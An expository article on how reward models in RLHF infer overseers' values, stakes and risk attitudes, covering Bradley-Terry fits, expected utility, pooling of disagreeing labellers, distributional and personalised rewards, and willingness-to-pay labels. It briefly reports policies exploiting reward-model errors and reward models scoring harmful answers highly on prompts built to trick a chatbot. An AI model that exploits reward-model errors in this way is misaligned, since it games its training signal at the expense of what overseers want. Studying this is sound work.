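# Inferring Human Overseers' Preferences, Stakes and Risk Attitudes for Reward Modelling

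## What a reward model is meant to learn from an overseer

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives each output of an AI system a numerical score, using what it learned from human judgments. Developers use one when they can recognise good behaviour, such as a helpful answer or careful work, but cannot write a formula for it. The system's overseers are the people whose judgments train, approve or correct it. They see only a small share of its outputs during training, and the reward model scores the rest in their place. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to obtain as much numerical reward as possible, and in RLHF that reward is the reward model's score.

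An overseer's preference for one output over another depends on what she values, how much she thinks is at stake and, when the result is uncertain, how she treats risk. The usual training label records which output she picked, but does not record these factors separately.

### From comparisons to scores

The idea of learning a reward from comparisons was a few years old when *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled it up to neural networks that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. Three processes ran at the same time. A policy, the part of the system that chooses actions, acted in its environment and trained to maximise scores from a second network. A human overseer compared pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marked one as better, called them equally good, or declined to compare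 them. The second network fitted its scores to the choices the overseer had made so far.

The contractors who gave most of the feedback worked from a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds to compare each pair of clips. On eight simulated robotics tasks, the system trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward formula. Results on Atari games were less even. On the driving game Enduro, training on human labels produced better play than training a standard algorithm on the true score, because people tended to favour any progress towards overtaking another car. On Qbert, the system never learned to beat the first level from human labels, perhaps because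 short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, using simulated rather than human answers, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. On Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long volleys.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the sequence that has become standard for language models. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers written by people. They then show annotators two answers to the same prompt and record which one they choose. To make the reward model, they replace the final layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number, and train the result on those choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly,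 with a penalty for drifting far from the model they started with, because without that penalty it tends to exploit errors in the reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a newer method, skips the separate reward model but keeps the same assumption about how people choose.

That assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

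Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two outputs, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, and the model predicts that an overseer will pick A about 73% of the time. A difference of 3 raises that to about 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Elo ratings in chess use the same principle, since the gap in points between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins.

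The training algorithm looks for scores that make the overseers' picks as probable as possible under the formula. This means minimising the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. If A scores one point higher than B, a pick of A adds 0.31 to this sum and a pick of B adds 1.31, so the less likely pick changes the scores more.

Only the differences between scores enter the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 predict the same choices as 2 and 1, and no number of comparisons will show which pair is right. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the given kind would determine it. Under this model, the differences between scores are identifiable but their zero point is not, so Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled the scores to have a mean of zero and a constant spread. They also assumed that the overseer answers at random 10% of the time, because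 the formula predicts near-certainty for large differences, whereas people sometimes slip even when the answer is obvious. With that correction, a difference of 3 predicts about a 91% chance that the overseer picks the higher-scored option, and no difference predicts more than 95%.

A single preference label contains little information about why an overseer chose one answer over another. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that this was true at its last update, and advises checking a recent source. The overseer preferred the second answer. She may have cared about the correct name, liked the caveat, or favoured the answer that appeared to have taken more effort. The label is the same in each case. Distinguishing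 between these reasons requires other pairs, such as a correct name without a caveat against a wrong name with one.

### One choice, several possible overseers

In the PRISM pair, the open question is about the overseer's values, meaning which features of an outcome she cares about and how she trades them off against each other. Stakes are how much she gains or loses, on one common scale, when an output or decision is right rather than wrong. Two decisions can involve the same values while one matters a thousand times more. Risk attitude is how she ranks an uncertain prospect against its average outcome. A risk-averse overseer will accept something worse than the average to avoid the uncertainty, a risk-neutral one treats the two as equal, and a risk-seeking one prefers the gamble.

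Suppose an AI agent has to move a company's database to a new server. It can migrate immediately, with a 5% chance of losing data, or back up the database first, which removes that risk but takes longer. The overseer looks at both plans and picks the backup.

To see what her pick might mean, we can score each outcome by the points an overseer loses, with a prompt and complete migration at zero. Suppose an overseer would lose 10 points from the delay and 100 from the loss of the data, and takes probabilities at face value. She would not ask for the backup, because a 5% chance of losing 100 points is an average loss of 5 points, which is less than 10. Three overseers who each differ from her in only one respect might ask for it. Anna would lose only 2 points from the delay. Beth would lose 4,000 points from the loss of the data. Carol has the original losses of 10 and 100 points but weights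 a 5% chance as if it were 20%, and a 1% chance as if it were 12%, a pattern that psychologists call probability weighting.

All three overseers pick the backup, but they disagree once the problem changes, as the table shows. Each cell compares how bad that overseer considers the danger with how bad the delay is.

| Danger if the agent migrates at once | Anna (delay is cheap) | Beth (loss is enormous) | Carol (small chances loom large) |
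|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of losing all the data | 5 against 2: backup | 200 against 10: backup | 20 against 10: backup |
| 1% chance of losing all the data | 1 against 2: migrate | 40 against 10: backup | 12 against 10: backup |
| 5% chance of losing a tenth of the data, at a tenth of the cost | 0.5 against 2: migrate | 20 against 10: backup | 2 against 10: migrate |

A reward model trained only on the first row has no basis for choosing among the columns, yet the policy it trains will encounter the cases in the other rows. If the overseer is Beth and training has in effect settled on Anna, the agent will run a 1% risk to save her a delay, accepting an expected loss of 40 points for a gain of 10. If the agent instead mistakes Anna for Beth, it will keep making backups that she would rather do without, which is less dramatic but probably more annoying. The figures are invented, and a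 real overseer may resemble all three to some degree.

### Expected utility

The arithmetic for Anna and Beth is a simple case of expected utility, the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. For a gamble L with outcomes x₁, x₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … Expected utility theory holds that a rational person prefers the option with the highest sum. Carol does not follow this rule, because she weights outcomes by something other than their probabilities. Philosophers disagree about whether that makes her irrational. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that the theory describes all rational preferences.

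A ranking of outcomes is not enough to calculate such a sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two even gambles, one between outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 and the other between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The first averages 3 and the second 2.5. But if the utilities only indicate order, the 5 could just as well be a 10, and then the second gamble averages 5 and ranks above the first. Averaging requires cardinal utilities, whose intervals are meaningful, and a ranking supplies only ordinal ones.

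Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed inferring the intervals between a person's utilities from their choices between gambles. The encyclopedia's example is a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds change until she finds the two options equally good. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her utility scale, which gives it a utility of 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1.

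The procedure presupposes that she evaluates lotteries by their expected utility in the first place. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed which preferences make that legitimate. They must satisfy four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, she prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
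- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that gives A or else C to one that gives B or else C at the same odds, whatever C may be.

An overseer's choices maximise the expected value of some utility function if and only if her preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Completeness is a stronger assumption than it looks, since people may have no settled view on how to compare very different goods. Continuity implies that no outcome is so bad that she would refuse every gamble containing it, yet many people deny that they would accept any chance of death for $10. The reply in the encyclopedia is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, and so accept a tiny chance of death. Independence is harder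 to defend as a description of how people choose, since people typically violate it in some well-known gambles.

The axioms don't fix the scale or zero point of utility, just as temperature can be measured equally well in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The traveller's utilities could just as well be 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, which would make Bangkok 4.

This freedom matters a good deal for the database. If we set the loss of the data at 0 and a prompt, complete migration at 1, the backup is at 0.98 for Anna, who minds the delay a fiftieth as much as the loss, and at 0.9975 for Beth. If the overseer maximises expected utility, her pick shows only that the backup is above 0.95 on this scale. If Beth minded the delay at 80 points rather than 10, her backup would also be at 0.98, and she would choose as Anna does in every row of the table, although forty times as many points would be at stake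 in each decision. Learning about stakes in this sense requires something beyond delay and data, such as a different decision that the same overseer must weigh against this one.

Comparing how strongly different people want something is harder still. Two travellers may have the same preferences over every lottery between the three cities, even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we can't compare the strength of their desires from these preferences without further assumptions.

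A convenient way to express a gamble's worth to one person is its certainty equivalent, the sure outcome she finds exactly as good as the gamble. The certainty equivalent of the traveller's lottery was Bangkok. When the outcomes are amounts of something, such as money or hours, comparing the certainty equivalent with the gamble's average outcome also gives a measure of her risk attitude.

Suppose that staff could rebuild the lost data by hand in 100 hours. Migrating at once then means a 5% chance of 100 hours' work, or 5 hours on average. An overseer who minds every hour equally would accept a sure delay of up to 5 hours to avoid the gamble. Her certainty equivalent equals the average loss, so she is risk-neutral. Another overseer might mind long stoppages more, so that her disutility grows with the square of the hours. For her the gamble has an expected disutility of 0.05 × 100² = 500, so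 she would accept a sure delay of up to √500, or about 22.4 hours, which is more than four times the average loss. An overseer who minded every hour equally but gave the 5% chance a weight of 22.4% would have the same certainty equivalent. A single certainty equivalent can therefore show that someone is risk-averse, but not whether this comes from how she values the outcomes or how she weighs the chances.

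### What reward modelling took over

Reward modelling drew on both this tradition and control theory, which had little to do with each other. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the first back to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, whose readers learned to judge an action by both the probability and the size of its good and bad results. The tradition continues through Jeremy Bentham's proposal to weigh everything in life on a single scale, Ramsey's first quantitative treatment, and von Neumann and Morgenstern. Control theory supplied the optimisation methods. In control theory, an engineer minimises a cost, such as a machine's energy use, and the cost function is known and fixed. The word "reward" came from the psychology of animal conditioning.

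Lambert and colleagues distinguish the assumptions a field states openly from the presumptions implicit in its practice. Among the presumptions they find in RLHF are that pairwise choices are a suitable basis for representing human values, that one model can represent many people by pooling their comparisons, and that the score remains a sound training target even though preferences shift over time and between contexts. The pooling appears in the Bradley-Terry formula, which, as Liu and colleagues note, in its standard use treats all annotators as sharing the same preference mechanism.

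Lambert later made the criticism more sharply in *Lecture 8*, part of the slides for his course on RLHF. He says that RLHF relies on the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem to justify fitting a single number, but that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold in RLHF: preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, can be intransitive, and have many dimensions. He also objects that the field treats costs, rewards and preferences as interchangeable, although a cost in control theory is a measurable physical quantity and a human preference is neither measurable in that way nor stable.

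The criticism seems right about people, but it treats two steps as one. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to comparisons of finished answers involves no gambles and does not need the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, though it does assume that choices follow a consistent score. The theorem becomes relevant later, when training maximises the average score over the answers a policy might give and so uses the scores as cardinal utilities. In the theorem, the intervals between utilities come from a person's choices among gambles, whereas in a Bradley-Terry fit they come from how often overseers pick one output over another. If nine in ten overseers pick the backup, the fitted difference in scores is ln 9, about 2.2, whether the database holds lunch orders or patient records.

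Lambert and colleagues also list the assumption that training extracts preferences uniformly. They ask whether it should, and whether instructions about healthcare should count the same as choices about food. The standard loss is a sum over comparisons, so it weights each label equally unless the developer decides otherwise.

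## Inferring what overseers value

### A weight for each feature

One pick between the two answers about the South African president could not separate the name from the caveat, but with more pairs a developer can estimate how much each feature counts for the overseer. Write φ₁(y), φ₂(y), … for the features of an answer y, and give each one a weight:

r(y) = w₁φ₁(y) + w₂φ₂(y) + …

Under the Bradley-Terry model, her pick then depends only on how the two answers differ in each feature. Liu and colleagues point out that this makes fitting the weights a logistic regression on those differences.

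Let φ₁ be 1 if the name is correct and 0 otherwise, and let φ₂ be 1 if the answer has a caveat and 0 otherwise. Suppose the overseer judges 20 pairs like the original, where the first answer has a correct name and a caveat and the second has a wrong name and no caveat, and picks the first 18 times. The likelihood of these picks is σ(w₁ + w₂)¹⁸ × (1 − σ(w₁ + w₂))². It peaks where σ(w₁ + w₂) = 0.9, so w₁ + w₂ = ln 9, or about 2.20. The picks provide an estimate only of the sum of the weights. Values for (w₁, w₂) of (2.2, 0), (0, 2.2) and (5, −2.8) fit equally well, although the last would describe someone who dislikes caveats.

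She then judges 20 pairs, each comparing a correct name without a caveat to a wrong name with one, and picks the correct name 15 times. This implies w₁ − w₂ = ln 3, or about 1.10. Solving the two equations gives w₁ = 1.65 and w₂ = 0.55, so she values a correct name three times as much as a caveat.

With a third kind of pair, two weights usually cannot match all of her choices exactly. The weights 1.65 and 0.55 predict that, when both answers have the correct name, she will pick the one with a caveat about 63% of the time. If she picks it in 16 of 20 pairs, no two weights reproduce all three proportions. The likelihood is then highest at about 1.83 and 0.94, which predict proportions of 94%, 71% and 72%, compared with the observed 90%, 75% and 80%. With so few pairs, the misfit may be due to chance, or she may value a caveat more when the name is correct, which a plain weighted sum cannot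 express.

The calculation also applies to choices among more than two answers. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) models the probability of picking an option as proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. Bradley-Terry is the case with two options.

The features in a reward model for language are usually the numbers a network uses to represent the text internally. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, has 4,096 of them. Weights on these numbers can predict choices well, but nobody can tell from a weight how much an overseer cares about honesty. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) therefore added four named features: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it refuses the request, and how closely it matches the prompt. They tested ten language models on HH-RLHF, a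 public dataset in which people compared a chatbot's answers for helpfulness or harmlessness. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect (ROC-AUC), the models scored below 0.74 from the text alone and up to 0.84 with the added features. Those features had weak effects individually and mattered more in combination. Even a large weight on length wouldn't prove that overseers value length, since longer answers may contain more of what they want.

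### Pooling overseers who disagree

So far all the labels came from one person, but a standard reward model pools labels from many people. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) points out that if one overseer prefers a formal answer and another a casual one, the pooled model scores the two answers about equally and satisfies neither person.

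*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as the overseer's identity, the instructions she was following, facts that only she could see, and lapses of judgment. The paper proves that when hidden context affects the labels, the pooled score from a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that it beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs.

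Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The table adds invented utilities for ten students.

| Answer | Utility for each of 8 wealthier students | Utility for each of 2 poorer students | Average utility | Borda count |
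|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Campus visits | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Pell Grant | 1 | 20 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

The Pell Grant answer has the highest average utility but the lowest Borda count, because eight of the ten students rank it last. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these students' picks would give scores of about 0.97, 0 and −0.97, and training would steer the chatbot towards essay tips. If the grant were worth 2,000 to each poorer student instead of 20, every label would stay the same.

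Preference learning can rank an answer above one that most overseers prefer. Suppose six overseers rank three answers A, B, C, and four rank them B, C, A. A wins six votes to four against either rival, but B comes out on top because it has the higher Borda count, 0.7 against 0.6. B scores higher because all ten overseers put it above C. If developers had left C out of the comparisons, A would have come out on top, so the result depends partly on which other answers are in the dataset.

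The result also depends on people reporting their preferences honestly. If the six supporters of A pretend to like B least, B's count falls to 0.4 and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues note this incentive to misreport, which social choice theorists have long known about in Borda count elections.

Pooling does less damage when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, independently of the others. The fitted scores then rank the options as their average utilities would. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because the grant's value varies far more between students than the value of essay tips does. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

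Whether average utility is the right target is a separate question. The Borda count in effect replaces each person's utility for an option with its percentile among her own utilities, which dampens extreme values. That hurts the poorer students here. But it would also limit the influence of a few people with extreme and dangerous wishes, as Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge.

### A distribution instead of one number

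Their own remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and the predicted probability of a pick is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number into a probability much as σ does. In the other version, the network assigns probabilities to a fixed list of score levels. A wide range for an answer suggests that people judge it by different standards. More data would not necessarily narrow the range, because it represents disagreement rather than a shortage of labels.

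HH-RLHF is a convenient test because people judged half its pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models on each half and on the mixture, without marking which instruction applied to which pair. They then calculated the share of variation in scores that came from the answers rather than from hidden context. For the version with a mean and standard deviation, that share was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture. The other version gave lower figures in the same order (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41), so both detected that the mixture combined two standards.

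An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Training on helpfulness labels alone raised this to 52.4%. Training on harmlessness labels alone lowered it to 3.7%, but that model was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers. When the researchers scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution, the version with fixed levels scored the harmful answer higher 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The researchers tested only the reward models' scores and did not train a chatbot on them.

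### Why pairs cannot fix the spread

Pairwise labels can't determine both a mean and a standard deviation for each answer. Suppose two answers have means of 2 and 1 and standard deviations of 1. The formula predicts that overseers pick the first 76% of the time. Means of 20 and 10 with standard deviations of 10 give the same prediction. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number always leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model avoids this problem of scale only because it fixes the amount of noise in advance. The share of variation that Siththaranjan and colleagues measured is unaffected because it is a ratio, so the multiplier cancels.

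To pin down the numbers, Fang and colleagues add labels for single answers. Each label records whether the answer's utility reaches a lower threshold τ₁, roughly "acceptable", and whether it reaches a higher one τ₂, roughly "good". Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of reaching them, and let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s·z₁

Suppose the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" are 0 and 1. If 84% of overseers find an answer acceptable and 50% find it good, z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, which gives a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If 69% find another answer acceptable and 50% find it good, z₁ is about 0.5, so the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. Two thresholds are enough because each answer has two unknowns, the mean and the standard deviation, and each threshold gives one equation. The unit, which is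 the distance between "acceptable" and "good", is still a convention, and the calculation assumes that all overseers place the two thresholds at the same points.

Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets with split votes, using language models from the Llama 3 family. With the 3-billion-parameter version and the MultiPref dataset, a Bradley-Terry model trained on the vote shares reached 71.7% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. A model with a mean and standard deviation but no anchors reached 73.2%, and the three anchored versions reached 78.4% to 82.1%. On a second test, PPE-P, an anchored version scored 58.2%, slightly below plain Bradley-Terry's 59.3%. The fitted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated without anchors and less correlated with them. The strong correlation suggests that the network without anchors had not separated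 quality from disagreement.

The anchor labels came from an existing reward model or a language model judge, not from overseers. The researchers set the label thresholds at quantiles of that model's scores. The models without anchors lacked this information, so some of the gain probably comes from a stronger model's scores rather than from solving the problem of scale. To estimate how much human overseers disagree, developers would need to ask several people whether each answer is acceptable and whether it is good.

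### A reward for each overseer

If the developer knows who gave each label, they need not treat the overseer's identity as hidden context. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate Bradley-Terry model to each person's comparisons. This works only if each person supplies enough comparisons.

Low-rank reward modelling (LoRe) needs less data per person. It learns a small set of reward functions that all overseers share, and then estimates only how much weight each person gives to each function. In its original form the weights cannot be negative. With a single shared function, two people with opposite tastes would therefore have to get the same ranking. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, allow negative weights, and split each person's weights into an average for the population and a personal deviation:

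r_u(y) = e(y) · V(w̄ + δ_u)

Here e(y) is the network's representation of the answer, V holds the shared functions, w̄ is the average weighting, and δ_u is person u's deviation from that average. Setting every δ_u to zero removes personalisation, so the resulting change in accuracy measures how much personalisation contributed.

They first tested the method on 60 simulated people with known preferences, who gave opposite verdicts on 37% of the pairs. A single reward for everyone predicted 52% of held-out choices, and personal rewards predicted 91%. They then tested it on 200 real participants in the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each, and 1,029 in PRISM, with about a tenth as much data per person. On Community Alignment, the fitted population reward predicted about 67% of held-out choices, 3 percentage points more than the reward model they had started from.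 Adding each person's deviation from the population reward changed accuracy by −0.07 points, with a margin of 0.19. Restricting the test to people with at least 200 comparisons made no difference. For newcomers, a deviation fitted to five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Personal deviations gave no reliable gain on PRISM either.

The method can find personal tastes when they are strong enough. After Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference to PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The real differences between people's tastes may be weaker or missing from this network's representation of the text, or people may apply their tastes inconsistently. The results do not distinguish between these explanations.

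This null result conflicts with more encouraging reports, including those for LoRe itself. Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce LoRe's published accuracies, and its creators told them that a bug in data preparation had affected those figures. Other successes come from benchmarks with invented users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) uses three popular benchmarks to compare personalised reward models that put a person's past choices into the prompt, compress them into a numerical profile, or adjust parameters for each person. Two of the benchmarks construct their users' preferences from dimensions of answer quality, and the third simulates users by mixing existing reward models. Good results on them show that a method can recover the kinds of preferences the designers built in. The Community Alignment test seems to measure more directly what developers need for real overseers, and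 it gives little reason to expect much from personal weights yet.

### Matching the share of people who agree

Many datasets record how the votes split but not who cast them. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning a small set of weighted reward functions. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that score the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it. If 70% of people choose A over B, functions with a combined weight of 0.7 should rank A higher. A single function that always ranks the majority's choice higher in effect predicts that 100% of people will choose A, which gives a squared error of 0.09 on this pair.

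Such a set need not correspond to real groups of people. Suppose half the overseers rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. B is nobody's favourite in the first population but is the favourite of half the second. Since the pairwise shares are the same in both, Halpern and colleagues aim for any set that matches the shares. To match the proportion of people who favour each answer, they would need richer questions, such as which of several answers is best.

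They prove that on the order of 1/ε reward functions are enough to keep the average squared error at or below ε, however large the population. Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general, so they build an approximate one in stages. They fit the first reward model to the vote shares, fit each later one to the remaining errors, and readjust the weights after each addition.

They tested this on four datasets. People had voted in three of them, with an average of about four to eight votes per pair, and ten existing reward models supplied the votes in the fourth. Two to four reward models were enough to match the vote shares on unseen prompts better than any single yes-or-no ranking could, and the gains tapered off at around six. A yes-or-no ranking is a fairly weak baseline, because a Bradley-Terry model outputs probabilities and so can also express a 70–30 split. However,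 it can't preserve that split once training maximises its single score. With a calibrated set of reward models, developers can train one policy on each and keep several viewpoints available.

### Asking in words

All these methods depend on someone having collected the right comparisons. In the South African president example, it would be quicker to ask the overseer whether she cared about the name or the caveat. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a language model conduct such interviews. The model invented borderline cases for people to judge in one version, asked yes-or-no questions in another, and asked open-ended questions in a third.

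Their preregistered experiments involved 388 participants, who each spent up to five minutes on one method and one topic. The topics were which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some participants answered questions, others wrote a description of their preferences, and, for the articles only, others labelled examples from a large collection. Participants then judged new cases, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 predicted their judgements from the transcript, description or labels. The score was the probability that GPT-4 gave to each participant's actual judgement.

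Interviews led to better predictions than no information on all three topics, although for email addresses the gain was statistically significant only on borderline cases. Interviews did better than people's own written descriptions in six of ten settings, or seven of ten when speed also counted. Yes-or-no questions did better than the descriptions on every topic, but with only 20 to 30 people per method and topic, the study was too small to rule out chance on the bread question. For articles, interviews did significantly better than labelled examples, even when an algorithm had picked a varied set of examples. Participants found interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less so.

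An interview can reveal conditions that nobody thought to code as features. One participant would accept stealing bread to feed a family but not to get back at the company that made it. To show this, a dataset of comparisons would need pairs that differed only in motive. The interviews also did not seem to change people's minds, since those who had talked to the model judged the new cases much like those who had only written a description.

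People are not always right about their own preferences, however. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Perhaps for this reason, predictions from written descriptions in the email task were slightly worse than predictions made without any information about people's preferences. Interviews may therefore be most useful for finding which features belong in a reward model, while actual choices remain the better guide to how much each feature matters.

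## Measuring how much each improvement matters

### Two improvements that win equally often

Comparisons and interviews can show which features of an answer an overseer cares about. A reward model must also capture how much a flaw in one conversation matters compared with a flaw in another, and overseers' choices between answers provide little information about that. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes two pairs of answers. The first pair differs only in an obvious spelling error, while the second contains one answer with accurate health information and one with dangerous medical advice. Overseers will pick the better answer nearly every time in both pairs, so a Bradley-Terry fit treats the two improvements as about equally large.

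Developers rarely observe even these proportions, because most datasets compare each pair of answers only once. The size of each score difference therefore depends on how the network generalises from other pairs.

The size of each improvement matters when training can improve some answers only by making others worse. Suppose model A corrects a medical error, an improvement worth 100 points to the overseer, while model B has slightly better wording on two other prompts, worth 0.2 points each. B is better on two of the three prompts, but A is better overall by 99.6 points. Whitfill and Slocum found signs of such trade-offs when they tracked 100 held-out examples through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO). The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples was higher at the end than at the start.

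### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always resolve these trade-offs correctly from ordinal labels, which record only which of two answers to a prompt is better. They assume that an overseer's preference over whole models satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. They show that no algorithm given only ordinal labels returns the overseer's most preferred model for every such preference and every set of models it might have to choose from.

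The proof needs only two models and two possible preferences. On a medical question, the first model gives safe advice and the second gives dangerous advice. On a request for a cover letter, the first makes a spelling slip and the second does not. Dora, who is building a health service, prefers the first model. Emma, who is building a writing tool that will rarely receive medical questions, prefers the second. Yet both prefer safe advice to dangerous advice and correct spelling to a slip, so their labels are identical. Any algorithm that learns from these labels must return the same model to both, so one of them gets the model she likes less. More labels don't help, because Dora and Emma would label every new pair alike too.

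Siththaranjan and colleagues' impossibility result depended on hidden context. Whitfill and Slocum's applies even when all the labels come from one perfectly consistent person.

A further result in the paper identifies the missing information. Two reward functions r₁ and r₂ represent the same preference over models exactly when

r₁(x, y) = a·r₂(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0

Here x is a prompt and y is an answer. The term b(x) lets each prompt have its own zero point, which is harmless because training never swaps an answer to one prompt for an answer to another. But the multiplier a must be the same for all prompts. We cannot use labels within prompts to establish this common unit, or therefore to determine how many spelling corrections are worth one medical correction.

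The theorem is about the worst case. If one available model gives the better answer to every prompt, for example, ordinal labels are enough to find it. The proof also assumes error-free labels. If overseers made fewer mistakes when more was at stake, their error rate would carry some information about stakes, but the spelling example makes it doubtful that they do.

### Asking for a price

We cannot tell how many points were at stake from Beth's choices about backups alone, because we need another decision to compare them with. Whitfill and Slocum use a decision about money. Their labellers ranked two answers and then stated their willingness to pay, which is the most they would spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one.

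If w is the price of moving from answer y to answer y′, the reward model is the function r that minimises the sum of

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

over all the labelled pairs. Suppose an overseer would pay $3 to get answer A instead of B, $1 to get B instead of C, and $5 to get A instead of C. These prices do not quite add up, since the first two imply $4 for the third. With C at zero, the best fit puts B at 1.33 and A at 4.67, which spreads the discrepancy evenly over the three prices. From her picks alone, a Bradley-Terry fit would keep pushing the three scores further apart, because she never picks the lower-scored answer.

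Training then maximises the average score as usual. Whitfill and Slocum prove that if the prices cover every pair of answers and equal the true differences in utility, this procedure always returns the most preferred model. They also derive a version of DPO that learns directly from prices.

Labellers may use money differently, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's prices by the standard deviation of those prices. Someone who names prices of $1, $2 and $9 then has the same scores as someone who names $10, $20 and $90 for the same improvements. This is right if the second person has more money to spend, but if she cares ten times as much about the improvements, it erases that difference. It can also mislead when people label different prompts, because it scales down the prices of a labeller who happens to get mostly serious cases.

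### What the prices added

Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 of these judgments from five labellers and published them as the CardinalPrefs dataset. The conversations came from HH-RLHF and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The labellers reported that each comparison took roughly 6–10% longer when they had to name a price. In one pair with a high price, the better answer listed common data structures and the other consisted only of the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In a pair with a low price, both answers correctly explained the term "nuclear family", and one was a little more formal and informative.

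Labellers valued some improvements in money and others relative to a reference improvement set at 1. Only one labeller valued each training example, so most of the valuations have no second opinion to check them against. On a small separate set, Whitfill and Slocum found about 67% "congruence" between labellers, but they do not explain how they calculated it. They also paid bonuses for congruence, which gave labellers a reason to guess what others would say.

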